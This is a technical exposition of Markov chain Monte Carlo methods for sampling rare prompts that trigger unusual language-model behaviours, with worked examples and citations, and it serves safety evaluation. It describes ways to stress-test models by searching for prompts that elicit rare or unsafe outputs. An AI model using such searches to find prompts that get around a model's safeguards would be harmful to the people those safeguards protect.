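# Markov chain proposals over token sequences for sampling rare prompts

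## The problem of sampling prompts that trigger a rare behaviour

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in response. Some prompts make a model do something it almost never does otherwise, such as repeating a phrase without end. One way to collect such prompts is Markov chain Monte Carlo. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In this case each state is a prompt, and the process repeatedly proposes an edit to the current prompt and keeps or discards it by a random rule. Under the right rule, the chain visits prompts in known proportions, unlike a search for the single most effective prompt. Those proportions can be used to work out what triggering prompts are typically like and how often one would turn up by chance. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the rule in 1953 for calculations in physics,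 and W. K. Hastings generalized it in 1970.

### Prompt distribution, score and rare event

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary V. A prompt of k tokens is a sequence x = (x₁, ..., xₖ). How rare a behaviour is depends on where the prompts come from, so "rare" always means rare under a *prompt distribution* p(x), which assigns a probability to every token sequence.

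Researchers have chosen p in different ways. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew every token independently from a fixed list, for example Spanish tokens weighted by how often they occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. That p is far more realistic and can be sampled, but nobody can compute the probability it gives to an edited conversation, which a Markov chain needs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built p artificially by drawing a random point from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and converting it into tokens by a fixed map. They warn that the resulting probabilities are controlled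 reference measures and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The same model can have quite different but equally valid failure probabilities under two choices of p.

The behaviour is a yes-or-no property of the model's output. Searching for it efficiently also requires a *score* s(x), a number that rises as the prompt x comes closer to triggering the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues used the length of the response in tokens as one score, and their rare event is that the length reaches a threshold. Wu and Hilton studied the event that the model's next token is a chosen target token. Their score is the target's logit, the raw number a model computes for each token before converting these numbers into probabilities. A high logit does not guarantee the event, because the target's logit must also be higher than every other token's.

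Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that the score needs intermediate values, not just two extremes, because a chain works by shifting a distribution gradually. For a behaviour like "the response is unsafe", they suggest a proxy, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. Their experiments hold the prompt fixed and sample the model's possible completions. The mathematics applies to prompts with little change, but the question then concerns chance in the model's input rather than in its output.

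### Why plain sampling fails

The obvious method is to draw n prompts from p, run the model on each, and count the hits. If the behaviour has probability P, the expected number of hits is nP, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − P)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nP) when P is small. When P is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton note, a count of zero does not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. It does give an upper bound on P of about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, but the bound is the same in both cases.

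A good estimate of a rare behaviour's probability needs more than a few hits. For a yes-or-no event with probability P, the general variance formula in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reduces to P(1 − P)/n for n samples, so the typical error, as a fraction of P, is about 1/√(nP). This error is about 32% with ten expected hits and 10% with a hundred. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) states that estimating a probability near 10⁻⁵ takes around a million samples, which would give about ten hits.

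Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling would record a hit in only about one run out of 15,000 at the bottom of the range. To get reference values, they ran small models on 2³² prompts, more than four billion, but even that many would produce only about four expected hits for an event of probability 10⁻⁹. The reference values for their rarest tokens are therefore uncertain by roughly half.

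Large developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports on about 1.3 million conversations across four model releases and puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be absent from a million-conversation run about 90% of the time.

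Such rates matter because deployed models receive so many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

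### Two targets for a chain

A chain that visited prompts in proportion to p would reach the rare event as seldom as plain sampling does. The chain needs a different target distribution that makes the event common and whose relation to p is known exactly. Two such targets are in use.

The *tilted distribution* multiplies p by an exponential reward for the score:

q(x) = p(x) exp(s(x)/T) / Z

The temperature T sets how strongly the score counts, and the normalising constant Z is the sum of p(x) exp(s(x)/T) over all token sequences. The tilted distribution is nearly p at very high T and concentrates on the highest-scoring prompts at very low T. Suppose prompt A has probability 10⁻⁶ and score 10, while prompt B has probability 10⁻³ and score 2. Under p, B is a thousand times as common as A. With T = 1, the tilt multiplies A's probability relative to B's by exp(8), about 2,981, so A becomes roughly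 three times as common as B. With T = 4, the factor is only about 7, and B is still about 135 times as common as A.

The exponential form is a good choice because it gives the distribution closest to the original prompts among all those with the same average score. This follows because, as Wu and Hilton note, q maximises the average score minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

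The *level set target* is p restricted to prompts whose score is at least some level L:

p(x) / P(s ≥ L) if s(x) ≥ L, and 0 otherwise

Here P(s ≥ L) is the total probability under p of prompts that score at least L. In the example, L = 5 keeps A and removes B. The remaining prompts keep their relative probabilities under p, so a prompt that scores far above L gets no extra weight. If the rare event is that the score reaches a threshold, setting L to that threshold gives the triggering prompts in exactly the proportions in which they would occur naturally. This is the target to use for finding out what a prompt probably looked like, given that the behaviour occurred.

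The tilted distribution is easier for a chain to explore than the level set target. Every prompt that is possible under p is also possible under q, so the chain can start from an ordinary prompt and pass through low-scoring text on its way from one kind of trigger to another. The level set target gives zero probability to prompts that score below L, so a chain must start from a prompt that scores at least L and can never move below that score. When L is the threshold for the event, the target's normalising constant, P(s ≥ L), is also the unknown probability to be estimated.

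### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

Nobody can compute either normalising constant by brute force, because the sum runs over every possible text. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm samples from a target π(x) without its normalising constant. It needs a *proposal* φ(x'|x), a rule that suggests a next text x' with known probability given the current text x. One step goes as follows.

1. From the current text x, draw a candidate x' from φ(x'|x).
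2. Compute the *acceptance ratio* r = π(x')φ(x|x') / (π(x)φ(x'|x)).
3. Draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1. If it is below r, move to x'. Otherwise stay at x.
4. Record the current text, counting x once more if the chain stayed put.

The target enters only through the ratio π(x')/π(x), so its normalising constant appears above and below the line and cancels. For the tilted distribution the acceptance ratio is

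r = p(x')/p(x) × exp((s(x') − s(x))/T) × φ(x|x')/φ(x'|x)

and every factor comes from evaluating two texts. For the level set target, the exponential drops out and r becomes zero whenever s(x') falls below L. Eshra and colleagues split this into two stages: they first propose and test a move as if the target were the unrestricted distribution, and then keep the result only if it lies in the level set.

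In the earlier example of A and B, with T = 1, the proposal might suggest each from the other equally often. A move from B to A then has r of about 3, so the chain always accepts it. A move from A to B has r of about 1/3, so the chain accepts it one time in three. In the long run the chain spends three times as long at A as at B, but it moves from A to B only a third as readily as from B to A, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent. If the proposal suggested A from B ten times as readily as B from A, the last factor in r would be 1/10 and r for the move from B to A would fall from about 3 to about 0.3. This would offset the extra suggestions, leaving the long-run share of time at A and B unchanged.

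This equality of traffic is called *detailed balance*. Let K(x'|x) be the probability that one full step, including the acceptance test, takes the chain from x to x'. Detailed balance requires that π(x)K(x'|x) = π(x')K(x|x') for every pair of texts. For Metropolis-Hastings, when x' differs from x, the left side is π(x)φ(x'|x) times the smaller of 1 and r, which equals the smaller of π(x)φ(x'|x) and π(x')φ(x|x'). Swapping x and x' leaves that expression unchanged, so detailed balance holds for any proposal. Summing both sides of the detailed balance equation over x shows that if the chain's current state has distribution π, so does its next state, which means that π is stationary.

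To converge to π from elsewhere, a chain with π as its stationary distribution must also be *irreducible*, meaning that it can get from any text with positive probability under the target to any other in a finite number of accepted moves. A careless proposal can prevent this. Dorman and colleagues describe one that cuts a sequence at a random point and rewrites everything after the cut. As they write it, the cut never comes before the first element, so a chain using only this proposal can never change its first element. Even with a sensible proposal, the level set target can break irreducibility if the high-scoring prompts form separate groups with no permitted edit leading from one group to another. The chain must also not cycle with a fixed period, but an irreducible chain cannot do so if it ever rejects a move and stays in place. When these conditions hold, averages along the chain converge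 to averages under π from any start, and the chain is a *faithful sampler*, meaning that its long-run distribution is exactly the intended one.

A chain may take many steps to converge to the target distribution. If it starts from an ordinary prompt, its first steps pass through text that has very low probability under the target, and users discard these steps as *burn-in*. Wu and Hilton dropped the first third of each run, and Dorman and colleagues dropped the first tenth. Both fractions are rules of thumb, because the convergence theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but does not give the number of steps needed to get close.

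### Total variation distance and mixing time

The usual measure of how far a chain's current distribution is from its target is the *total variation distance*. For two distributions μ and ν, it is half the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)| over all x. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under μ and ν, so at distance 0.1, no event's probability differs by more than ten percentage points.

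The *mixing time* is the smallest number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a chosen distance ε of its target, whatever its starting point. Mathematicians usually set ε to 1/4. This loose threshold is enough because running the chain for m mixing times reduces the distance to at most 2⁻ᵐ. After ten mixing times, for example, the distance is less than a thousandth.

Total variation distance measures absolute error, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare event is badly wrong. If we remove an event of probability 10⁻⁶ from p and rescale the rest, the new distribution is only 10⁻⁶ from p in total variation, but it never produces the event the researcher is looking for. A small distance is informative about an event only if the event is common under the target distribution, which is another reason to run the chain on a tilted or restricted distribution.

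### Why text is harder than continuous inputs

There are |V|ᵏ sequences of k tokens. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and their prompts run from 21 to 34 tokens, which gives between about 10⁹⁸ and 10¹⁵⁹ sequences before any restriction on which tokens may appear. The difficulty is moving from one sequence to another. The number of sequences alone does not rule out the method, since Markov chains often work well in continuous spaces, which have infinitely many points.

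In a continuous space, a Markov chain can always take smaller steps. One standard proposal, which Parulekar and Liu (2026) use on a model's internal activations in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, moves a short way along the gradient of the log target and adds random noise, with a single number setting the step length. If the chain rejects too many moves, the user can reduce that number. With a small enough step, the candidate hardly differs from the current state, so on a smooth target the chain accepts nearly every move. Steps between token sequences can't be shrunk this way, because the smallest substitution replaces one whole token, which can reverse a sentence's meaning. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so token 501 is no closer in meaning to token 500 than to any other. A 21-token prompt also has over a million versions that differ from it in exactly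 one position, and computing the exact score of each takes a run of the model.

Most of those neighbours are also gibberish. Putting a random token into the middle of an ordinary sentence usually makes it far less probable under any p that resembles real language. If p(x') is 100,000 times smaller than p(x), the score stays the same, and the proposal is symmetric, the chain accepts the edit on average once in 100,000 attempts. For an even chance of acceptance, the score would have to rise by almost 11 times T. The severity of this problem depends on the choice of p. Wu and Hilton draw tokens independently, so their prompts are already nonsensical and one more odd word makes little difference. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the same work, calls the independence assumption "a pretty restrictive choice", and the assumption hides much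 of the difficulty that fluent prompts would bring.

One response is to run the chain in a continuous space instead of over tokens. Parulekar and Liu sample activations because, they report, searches over discrete tokens often find no trigger for the rarest targets and return an estimate of zero. Their chain targets a distribution fitted to typical activations, so its estimates are only as good as that fit. Eshra and colleagues run their chain in a Gaussian space that they map to prompts, where steps can be made shorter or longer. But their map sends each point to the nearest tokens, so whole regions of the space correspond to the same prompt, and a short step either changes nothing or still replaces a whole token.

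### What an estimator does with the chain

Two families of estimators use such a chain to estimate the event's probability. Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution q under which the event is common and weights each hit by p(x)/q(x), which corrects the distortion on average. Williams and colleagues propose a correction of this kind for the tail risks that their own sampling misses. Re and colleagues give the q that minimises the variance. For a yes-or-no event, it is p restricted to the event, which is the level set target at the threshold. The weight of every hit is then the unknown probability itself, so in practice the chain usually runs on the tilted distribution, and its samples are also used to estimate Z. Multilevel splitting and its close relative, subset simulation, use the level set target directly. They raise L in stages and estimate the small probability as a product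 of larger ones, each the share of prompts at one level that also reach the next. After each stage, they keep only the higher-scoring prompts and run the chain from copies of these to produce fresh samples from the new level set.

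## Changing one token at a time

The simplest proposal edits a single token. The chain picks one of the k positions of the current prompt x at random, draws a replacement token v for that position, and applies the acceptance test to the resulting prompt x'. The choice of distribution for v determines how often the chain accepts an edit and how many model evaluations each step needs.

### Three ways to draw the replacement

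Suppose first that the chain draws v uniformly from the vocabulary. It proposes x' from x with probability 1/k for the position times 1/|V| for the token, and it would propose x from x' with the same probability. The two cancel, so for the tilted distribution the acceptance ratio is

r = p(x')/p(x) × exp((s(x') − s(x))/T)

Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare under p, so the first factor is usually tiny and the chain rejects most swaps that do not raise the score. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) expect naive random edits of this kind to have a near-zero acceptance rate for fluent text (*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*).

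Drawing v from p's own token frequencies removes this obstacle if p draws its tokens independently, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments. Let pᵢ be the distribution of the token at position i. The chain proposes the swap with probability pᵢ(v)/k and would propose its reversal with probability pᵢ(xᵢ)/k. Since p(x')/p(x) equals pᵢ(v)/pᵢ(xᵢ), everything except the score cancels:

r = exp((s(x') − s(x))/T)

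The chain accepts every edit that does not lower the score. For the level set target, it instead accepts an edit if s(x') is at least L and rejects it otherwise.

When p is a language model, overall token frequencies are a poor guide, because they ignore context. A closer equivalent is to draw v from the model's prediction given the text to its left. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, do this to find questions that lead a model to a given answer. Their target is the probability of the question times the probability of the answer given the question, which is the tilted distribution with T = 1 and the answer's log-probability as the score. The new token's own probability cancels, but its effect on the rest of the prompt does not:

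r = p(later tokens | earlier tokens, v) / p(later tokens | earlier tokens, xᵢ) × exp((s(x') − s(x))/T)

A replacement word that fits the words before it can still make the next word very improbable. The acceptance rate in these experiments settled at about 2%, averaged over single-token swaps and some larger edits, even though the chains started from fluent questions. A variant that drew replacements from a model trained to predict text from right to left did no better.

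A Gibbs step avoids rejection altogether. It draws v from the target's exact conditional distribution at position i, given x₋ᵢ, the tokens at all the other positions:

π(v | x₋ᵢ) = π(x with v at position i) / Σ_w π(x with w at position i)

x and x' differ only at position i, so the sum in the denominator is the same for both. So π(x')/π(x) equals π(v | x₋ᵢ)/π(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ). The correction for the proposal is the reciprocal of this fraction, which makes r always 1.

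However, the current token is one of the candidates, and the step often draws it again. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of images of handwritten digits, in which nearly every pixel is background and redrawing a pixel almost never changes it. Du and colleagues therefore exclude the current token from their single-token proposal and correct for this in the acceptance test.

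### Counting model evaluations

A uniform or frequency-weighted swap requires only one new score evaluation, because the chain has already stored s(x). If p draws tokens independently, p(x')/p(x) can be looked up in a table, which takes negligible compute.

An autoregressive p takes more computation. It calculates the probability of a text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Changing token i changes the factor for that token and every later one, so the chain has to rescore the prompt from position i to the end. If positions are chosen at random, that is about half the prompt on average. A transformer can rescore these tokens in a single run if it has stored its results for the earlier ones.

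A Gibbs step needs the score of every candidate. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a single step over the full vocabulary would use about three quarters of the 65,536 model calls that Wu and Hilton allowed for a whole estimate. If p is autoregressive, one run gives the probability of every possible token at position i given the text to its left. But each candidate changes p's internal state at all later positions, so p also has to be rerun over the rest of the prompt for each one. One run of p covers all the candidates only at the last position, and even there the scores still have to be computed one by one.

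*CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reduces this computation by shortlisting candidate words. It generates sentences under constraints, such as containing certain keywords. A whole sentence cannot be more probable than its left part up to and including the candidate word, or than its right part from that word on. A forward and a backward language model can compute these two bounds for all words with little computation, and the chain drops every candidate for which either bound is low. It then samples from the exact conditional distribution over the remaining candidates and always accepts the result. This is correct only if the current word is on the shortlist. Otherwise, the same move could never bring it back, so r is zero and a correct sampler would have to reject. Another way to save evaluations is to use a gradient to estimate the effect of all candidates at once.

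### Two tokens that have to match

Wu and Hilton motivate their Markov chain with the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. A distribution that draws each token independently cannot represent this dependence. The tilted distribution can, but a chain that changes one token at a time explores it slowly.

The smallest version of the problem has prompts of two tokens, each uniform over 1,000 words, with s/T = 10 if the words match and 0 otherwise. Under p, matching pairs have a total probability of 0.1%. The tilt multiplies their weight by exp(10), about 22,026, which raises their share to 95.7%. A good sampler should therefore spend almost all its time on matching pairs, split evenly among all 1,000.

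To get from "cat cat" to "dog dog" by single swaps, the chain must pass through a mismatch such as "cat dog". A uniform swap proposes a mismatch 999 times in 1,000, and the chain accepts it with probability exp(−10), so the chance of leaving a matching pair is about 4.5 in 100,000 per step. Frequency-weighted swaps are identical here because p is uniform. In a Gibbs step, the matching word has weight 22,026 and the 999 others have weight 1 each, so the chance of leaving is 999/23,025, or 4.3%. A Gibbs step is therefore nearly a thousand times more likely to leave the pair, but it requires 1,000 evaluations.

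| | Uniform swap | Gibbs step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving a matching pair, per step | 0.0045% | 4.3% |
| Score evaluations per step | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average evaluations before leaving | 22,000 | 23,000 |
| Average evaluations before reaching a different matching pair | 23,000 | 47,000 |

Per evaluation, the Gibbs step is no better than the uniform swap, and in the last row it is worse. After it moves from "cat cat" to "cat dog", the next step almost always restores a match, and about half the time that match is "cat cat" again. After a uniform swap to a mismatch, the chain moves among mismatches for about 1,000 steps, and both words have nearly always changed by the time it finds a new match. Excluding the current word does not help the Gibbs step either, because the chain would then always propose a mismatch from a matching pair, and the acceptance test would reject it 95.7% of the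 time. The Gibbs step's advantage is that its 1,000 evaluations are independent, so they can run in parallel as one batch.

The problem is much worse with the level set target. Suppose L is set so that the two words must match. Changing either word of "cat cat" gives a prompt with zero probability, so the chain rejects the swap, and a Gibbs step always draws "cat" again. The chain therefore stays at its starting pair forever, although 999 other pairs are equally probable. Running it longer doesn't help, because the chain is not irreducible. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the problem, since the Gibbs version accepts 100% of its moves. Reaching the other pairs requires a proposal that can change both words together.

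### Replacements from a masked language model

A masked language model predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. For ordinary text this looks like an ideal source of replacements: hide token i, run the model once, and draw v from the resulting distribution m(v | x₋ᵢ). The same run supplies the probability of the reverse move, because x and x' are identical once token i is hidden. The acceptance ratio is

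r = π(x')/π(x) × m(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ)/m(v | x₋ᵢ)

In 2019, Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed skipping the acceptance test and treating each draw as a Gibbs step. This would be valid if the model's predictions for all positions were the conditionals of a single joint distribution over whole texts, but they may not be. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives a counterexample with two tokens and a vocabulary of a and b. Given the second token, the first is the same with probability 99%, but given the first, the second is a or b with equal probability.

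These rules contradict each other because they give two different values for the probability of "b b" relative to "a a". Changing the second token first, through "a b", gives a ratio of 1 × 99 = 99. Changing the first token first, through "b a", gives 1/99 × 1 = 1/99, and no joint distribution can have both ratios.

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains why such conflicts can arise by counting free parameters. A joint distribution over k tokens has |V|ᵏ − 1 of them. The predictions for one hidden token at a time have k(|V|ᵏ − |V|ᵏ⁻¹), nearly k times as many when the vocabulary is large. In the two-token example, the counts are three and four. Nothing in the model's structure forces these predictions to agree. An autoregressive model has exactly |V|ᵏ − 1 free parameters, and its predictions cannot conflict in this way.

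The conflicts in real models are substantial. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on 300 random cases for each of five masked models and found that they typically disagreed by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.2. Young and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in 7,431 sets of word pairs, using a somewhat different measure.

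Sana and colleagues prove that a chain that skips the test still converges to some distribution, provided that every token always has a positive probability. But that distribution has no known formula, so an estimator that has to weight each sample by p(x)/q(x) cannot use the samples.

The acceptance test fixes this because it uses m only as a proposal. The researcher specifies the target separately, and the chain converges to it whether or not m is consistent. Goyal and colleagues built their targets from the masked model itself, by hiding each token of a sentence in turn and adding up either the logits or the log-probabilities of the true tokens. In German-to-English translation, the log-probability version reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations, out of 100) of 24.7, compared with 9.0 for the chain without the test. For free text from a large BERT model,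 human raters scored the logit version's fluency at an average of 2.25 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.15 without the test.

The correction made the chains slower in two ways. Scoring a sentence of k tokens takes k runs of the masked model, so one pass over all positions needs on the order of k² runs instead of k. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) describes a model that predicts all positions in a single run, which would remove the extra factor of k. The share of steps that changed the text also fell, from 36% to between 11% and 13% in translation and from 58% to 10% or less in free text. The translation chains accepted about 90% of their proposals, but most of the accepted proposals kept the existing token.

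These results probably overstate how well masked-model proposals would work for rare prompts, because the proposal and target came from the same model. In a preliminary experiment, Goyal and colleagues kept the masked model as the proposal but made the autoregressive model GPT-2 the target. They report a high rejection rate and little exploration, without giving figures. A chain for rare prompts would have the same mismatch, and its target would also include a score that the masked model does not use. If p draws tokens independently, a masked model would help little, since it favours words that fit their context and p does not depend on context.

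Longer texts can get stuck in the same way as the matching pair. In one of Sana and colleagues' uncorrected BERT chains, a string of 15 full stops remained for 4,950 of 10,000 steps because each full stop made the others almost certain.

### Insertions and deletions

All the moves so far keep the prompt at k tokens. Miao and colleagues choose with equal probability between replacing, inserting and deleting a token.

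The acceptance ratio has to pair each insertion with the deletion that undoes it. Suppose x has n tokens. The chain attempts an insertion with probability a, picks one of the n + 1 gaps (including the two ends), and draws a new token v with probability g(v). To undo this, it must attempt a deletion, with probability d, and pick the new token out of n + 1. The two factors of 1/(n + 1) cancel, which leaves

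r(insertion) = π(x')/π(x) × d / (a × g(v))

For a deletion, the ratio is the reciprocal of the one for putting the deleted token back:

r(deletion) = π(x')/π(x) × a × g(deleted token) / d

Suppose that inserting a word makes the text 1,000 times less probable under the target, that g(v) is 1/100, and that a equals d. The chain accepts the insertion one time in ten. The deletion that reverses it has r = 10, so the chain always accepts it.

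The position factors cancel only if the chain picks positions in this way, as in the scheme of Nando Tezoh and colleagues. Miao and colleagues describe picking one of the n existing words and inserting at its position, so the insertion carries a factor of 1/n and the deletion 1/(n + 1). The ratio r should therefore include n/(n + 1), which their published ratios omit. The error is only 9% for a ten-word sentence, but it accumulates with every insertion, so the chain samples each text in proportion to its target probability times its length. A 20-word text gets twice the weight it should have relative to a 10-word one. This hardly matters for writing good sentences, but it would bias a probability estimate.

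In their paraphrasing experiments, the chains accepted 8.0% to 10.8% of insertions but only 2.9% to 5.1% of deletions. Both moves were equally likely to be attempted, so the sentences were still growing on average when these rates were measured. In a converged chain, accepted insertions and deletions balance and the average length stays constant. These chains had therefore not yet reached their long-run distribution.

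If prompts can vary in length, p must also be a probability distribution over prompts of all lengths. A language model that never predicts the end of a text doesn't define one, because the probabilities of all texts of each length add up to 1, making the total over all lengths infinite. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) points out this problem. To avoid it, p needs either an end-of-text token or an explicit distribution over lengths.

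With insertion and deletion, a chain can in principle get from any text to any other by deleting every token and inserting new ones, but only if every text on the way has positive probability under the target. Suppose the target allows every prompt of two or more tokens whose last two tokens match. A prompt that ends in "cat cat" can gain or lose tokens earlier on, and it can gain a third "cat" at the end. But any single edit that puts a different token last breaks the match, so the chain never reaches a prompt that ends in "dog dog".

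## Using gradients to choose the replacement token

A Gibbs step takes a lot of compute because it runs the model once for every candidate token to get its score. If the model's weights are available, a gradient can instead estimate all these scores at once. The chain then proposes tokens with higher estimated scores more often, and the acceptance test corrects for errors in the estimates.

### One backward pass for every swap

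A gradient describes how a function responds to small changes in its inputs, so tokens must be in a form that can change by small amounts. A *one-hot vector* has one entry for each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token it represents and 0 everywhere else. A language model normally starts by looking up the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, in a table with one row per token. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) points out that multiplying the one-hot vector by this table gives the same row. Unlike the lookup, this multiplication has a derivative. A prompt of k tokens becomes a k × |V| grid of numbers, and the score becomes a function of any such grid, including grids that correspond to no text because they contain blends such as 90% "cat" and 10% "dog".

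Let gᵢ(v) be the derivative of the score with respect to the entry for token v at position i, computed at the current prompt x. Replacing xᵢ by v lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. To first order, the score therefore changes by

s(x') − s(x) ≈ gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(xᵢ)

One backward pass through the model gives the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding at every position. The dot product of the derivative at position i with the embedding of token v is gᵢ(v), so a single matrix multiplication computes gᵢ(v) for every position and token. For a 21-token prompt and the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, one forward and one backward pass give about a million swap estimates.

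### Locally balanced proposals

Suppose for now that the chain knows the exact ratio t = π(x')/π(x) for every neighbour x' of the current prompt. It still has to decide how strongly to favour the better neighbours. Zanella (2017), in *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces*, studied proposals that give each neighbour a weight h(t):

φ(x'|x) = h(π(x')/π(x)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the weights over all neighbours of x. The acceptance ratio is

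r = t × h(1/t)/h(t) × Z(x)/Z(x')

Suppose a neighbour is 100 times as probable as the current state. If h is constant, the proposal does not depend on the target. The factor t × h(1/t)/h(t) is then 100 for the move up and 1/100 for the move back, so the chain rejects most moves back. Setting h(t) = t picks neighbours in proportion to their target probability, which changes the factor to 1/100 for the move up and 100 for the move back. This proposal favours the more probable state so heavily that the test rejects most moves up, unless Z(x)/Z(x') is large enough to compensate.

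The compromise is to make this factor equal to 1 for every t, which requires

h(t) = t × h(1/t)

Zanella calls a proposal with this property *locally balanced*. Its acceptance ratio is Z(x)/Z(x'), which is close to 1 if x and x' have similar surroundings. He also proves that, as the steps become small, the long-run distribution of the proposal without an acceptance test approaches π only if h satisfies the condition. With h(t) = t, the limit is proportional to π², which exaggerates every difference in probability.

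A second theorem shows that, for any h, the smaller of h(t) and t × h(1/t) satisfies the condition and gives a chain at least as efficient as h does, up to a constant factor. This factor tends to 1 in large systems where one move barely changes the surroundings, which Zanella expects when each variable interacts with only a limited number of others. In a transformer, any token can interact with any other, and a prompt of 20 or 30 tokens is not a large system. The factor may therefore not be close to 1 for prompts, so the theorem is only a guide there.

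Several functions satisfy the condition, including √t, t/(1 + t), and the smaller of 1 and t. Zanella found that t/(1 + t) gives the shortest mixing time for independent binary variables, but *LSB* (2021) reports that the best function depends on the target and describes a way to learn it. The square root is a standard choice because it is convenient with log-probabilities. √t equals exp((log π(x') − log π(x))/2), so an estimate of the change in log-probability can be halved and used directly as the exponent. Grathwohl and colleagues derive the factor of one half by weighting each neighbour by exp(change/τ). The change then enters the acceptance ratio multiplied by 1 − 2/τ, which is zero when τ = 2.

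Zanella tested these proposals on orderings of 500 items. When probabilities varied widely between orderings, locally balanced proposals were 10 to 100 times as efficient as the alternatives for the same computing time. On nearly flat targets, blind proposals produced more accepted moves per unit of time, because computing the ratios took more time than it saved. The version with h(t) = t rejected almost every move when it started from an improbable ordering. This matters for rare prompts because a chain that starts from an ordinary prompt usually starts somewhere improbable under the tilted distribution.

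### Gibbs-with-Gradients

An exact locally balanced proposal would need about a million model runs per step for a 21-token prompt. Gibbs-with-Gradients, by Grathwohl and colleagues, replaces the exact changes with gradient estimates. Let f(x) be log π(x) without its normalising constant. For the tilted distribution, f(x) = log p(x) + s(x)/T. One step goes as follows.

1. Run the model forwards and backwards at x, and estimate the change in f for every combination of position and new token.
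2. Draw the position and token together, with probability proportional to exp(estimated change/2).
3. Run the model forwards and backwards at the new prompt x', and compute the probability of drawing the swap that leads back to x.
4. Accept or reject with the usual ratio, using the exact values of f.

The test uses the exact f and the proposal's actual probabilities, so errors in the gradient slow the chain down but don't change its long-run distribution. If the sampler stores the results from x' for the next step, each step needs only one new forward and backward pass.

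Halving the estimates also helps when they are inexact. The ratio r is Z(x)/Z(x') times an exponential, whose exponent is the true change in f minus the average of two estimates of that change, one from the gradient at x and one from the gradient at x'. If f is quadratic between the two prompts, the errors of the two estimates cancel and the exponent is zero. Curvature can still lower the acceptance rate by changing Z(x)/Z(x').

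Grathwohl and colleagues also bound the loss of efficiency from using estimates. Their measure is the spectral gap, a number that is larger for chains that mix faster. The gap is at least c times that of the exact proposal, with

c = exp(−L D²/2)

L is the fastest rate at which the gradient of f can change with distance, and D is the distance to the farthest neighbour. The paper's example is a weakly coupled Ising model, a grid of binary variables in which each interacts with its nearest neighbours. There L is at most 0.8 and D is 1, so c is 0.67 for a grid of any size. Even here the bound is pessimistic. No variable interacts with itself, so f is linear in each one, which makes the gradient estimate of a single flip exact and the true loss zero.

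For tokens, the bound is too weak to be useful. A swap changes two entries of the one-hot grid by 1 each, so D² = 2 and c = exp(−L). If L were 10, the bound would guarantee only 0.005% of the exact proposal's efficiency. Lowering T weakens the bound further, because f contains the score divided by T.

The experiments are more encouraging. Grathwohl and colleagues used the sampler to train deep networks that assign probabilities to binary images. It needed 40 steps per training update, while an ordinary Gibbs sampler needed 800 and took 9.52 times as long. On images with 256 possible values per pixel, each step of their sampler takes two evaluations, compared with 256 for a Gibbs step. They also report good results on Ising models and on protein sequence models with only pairwise interactions. But in both, f is linear in each position, so those results do not show how well the sampler works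 when the gradient has errors.

The paper reports one preliminary experiment on text, with sentences of up to 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The target was a small recurrent network, and the sampler chose among about 200,000 swaps at each step. Just over 70% of its proposals were accepted. Because each step needs two evaluations instead of the 10,000 that Gibbs sampling needs, the paper concludes that the method is at least 3,500 times as efficient. That figure compares evaluations per accepted move, not how fast either chain explores. The network had also been trained on this sampler's own output, which may have made it an easier target for the sampler, whereas a chain for rare prompts has to work with a transformer that was not trained this way.

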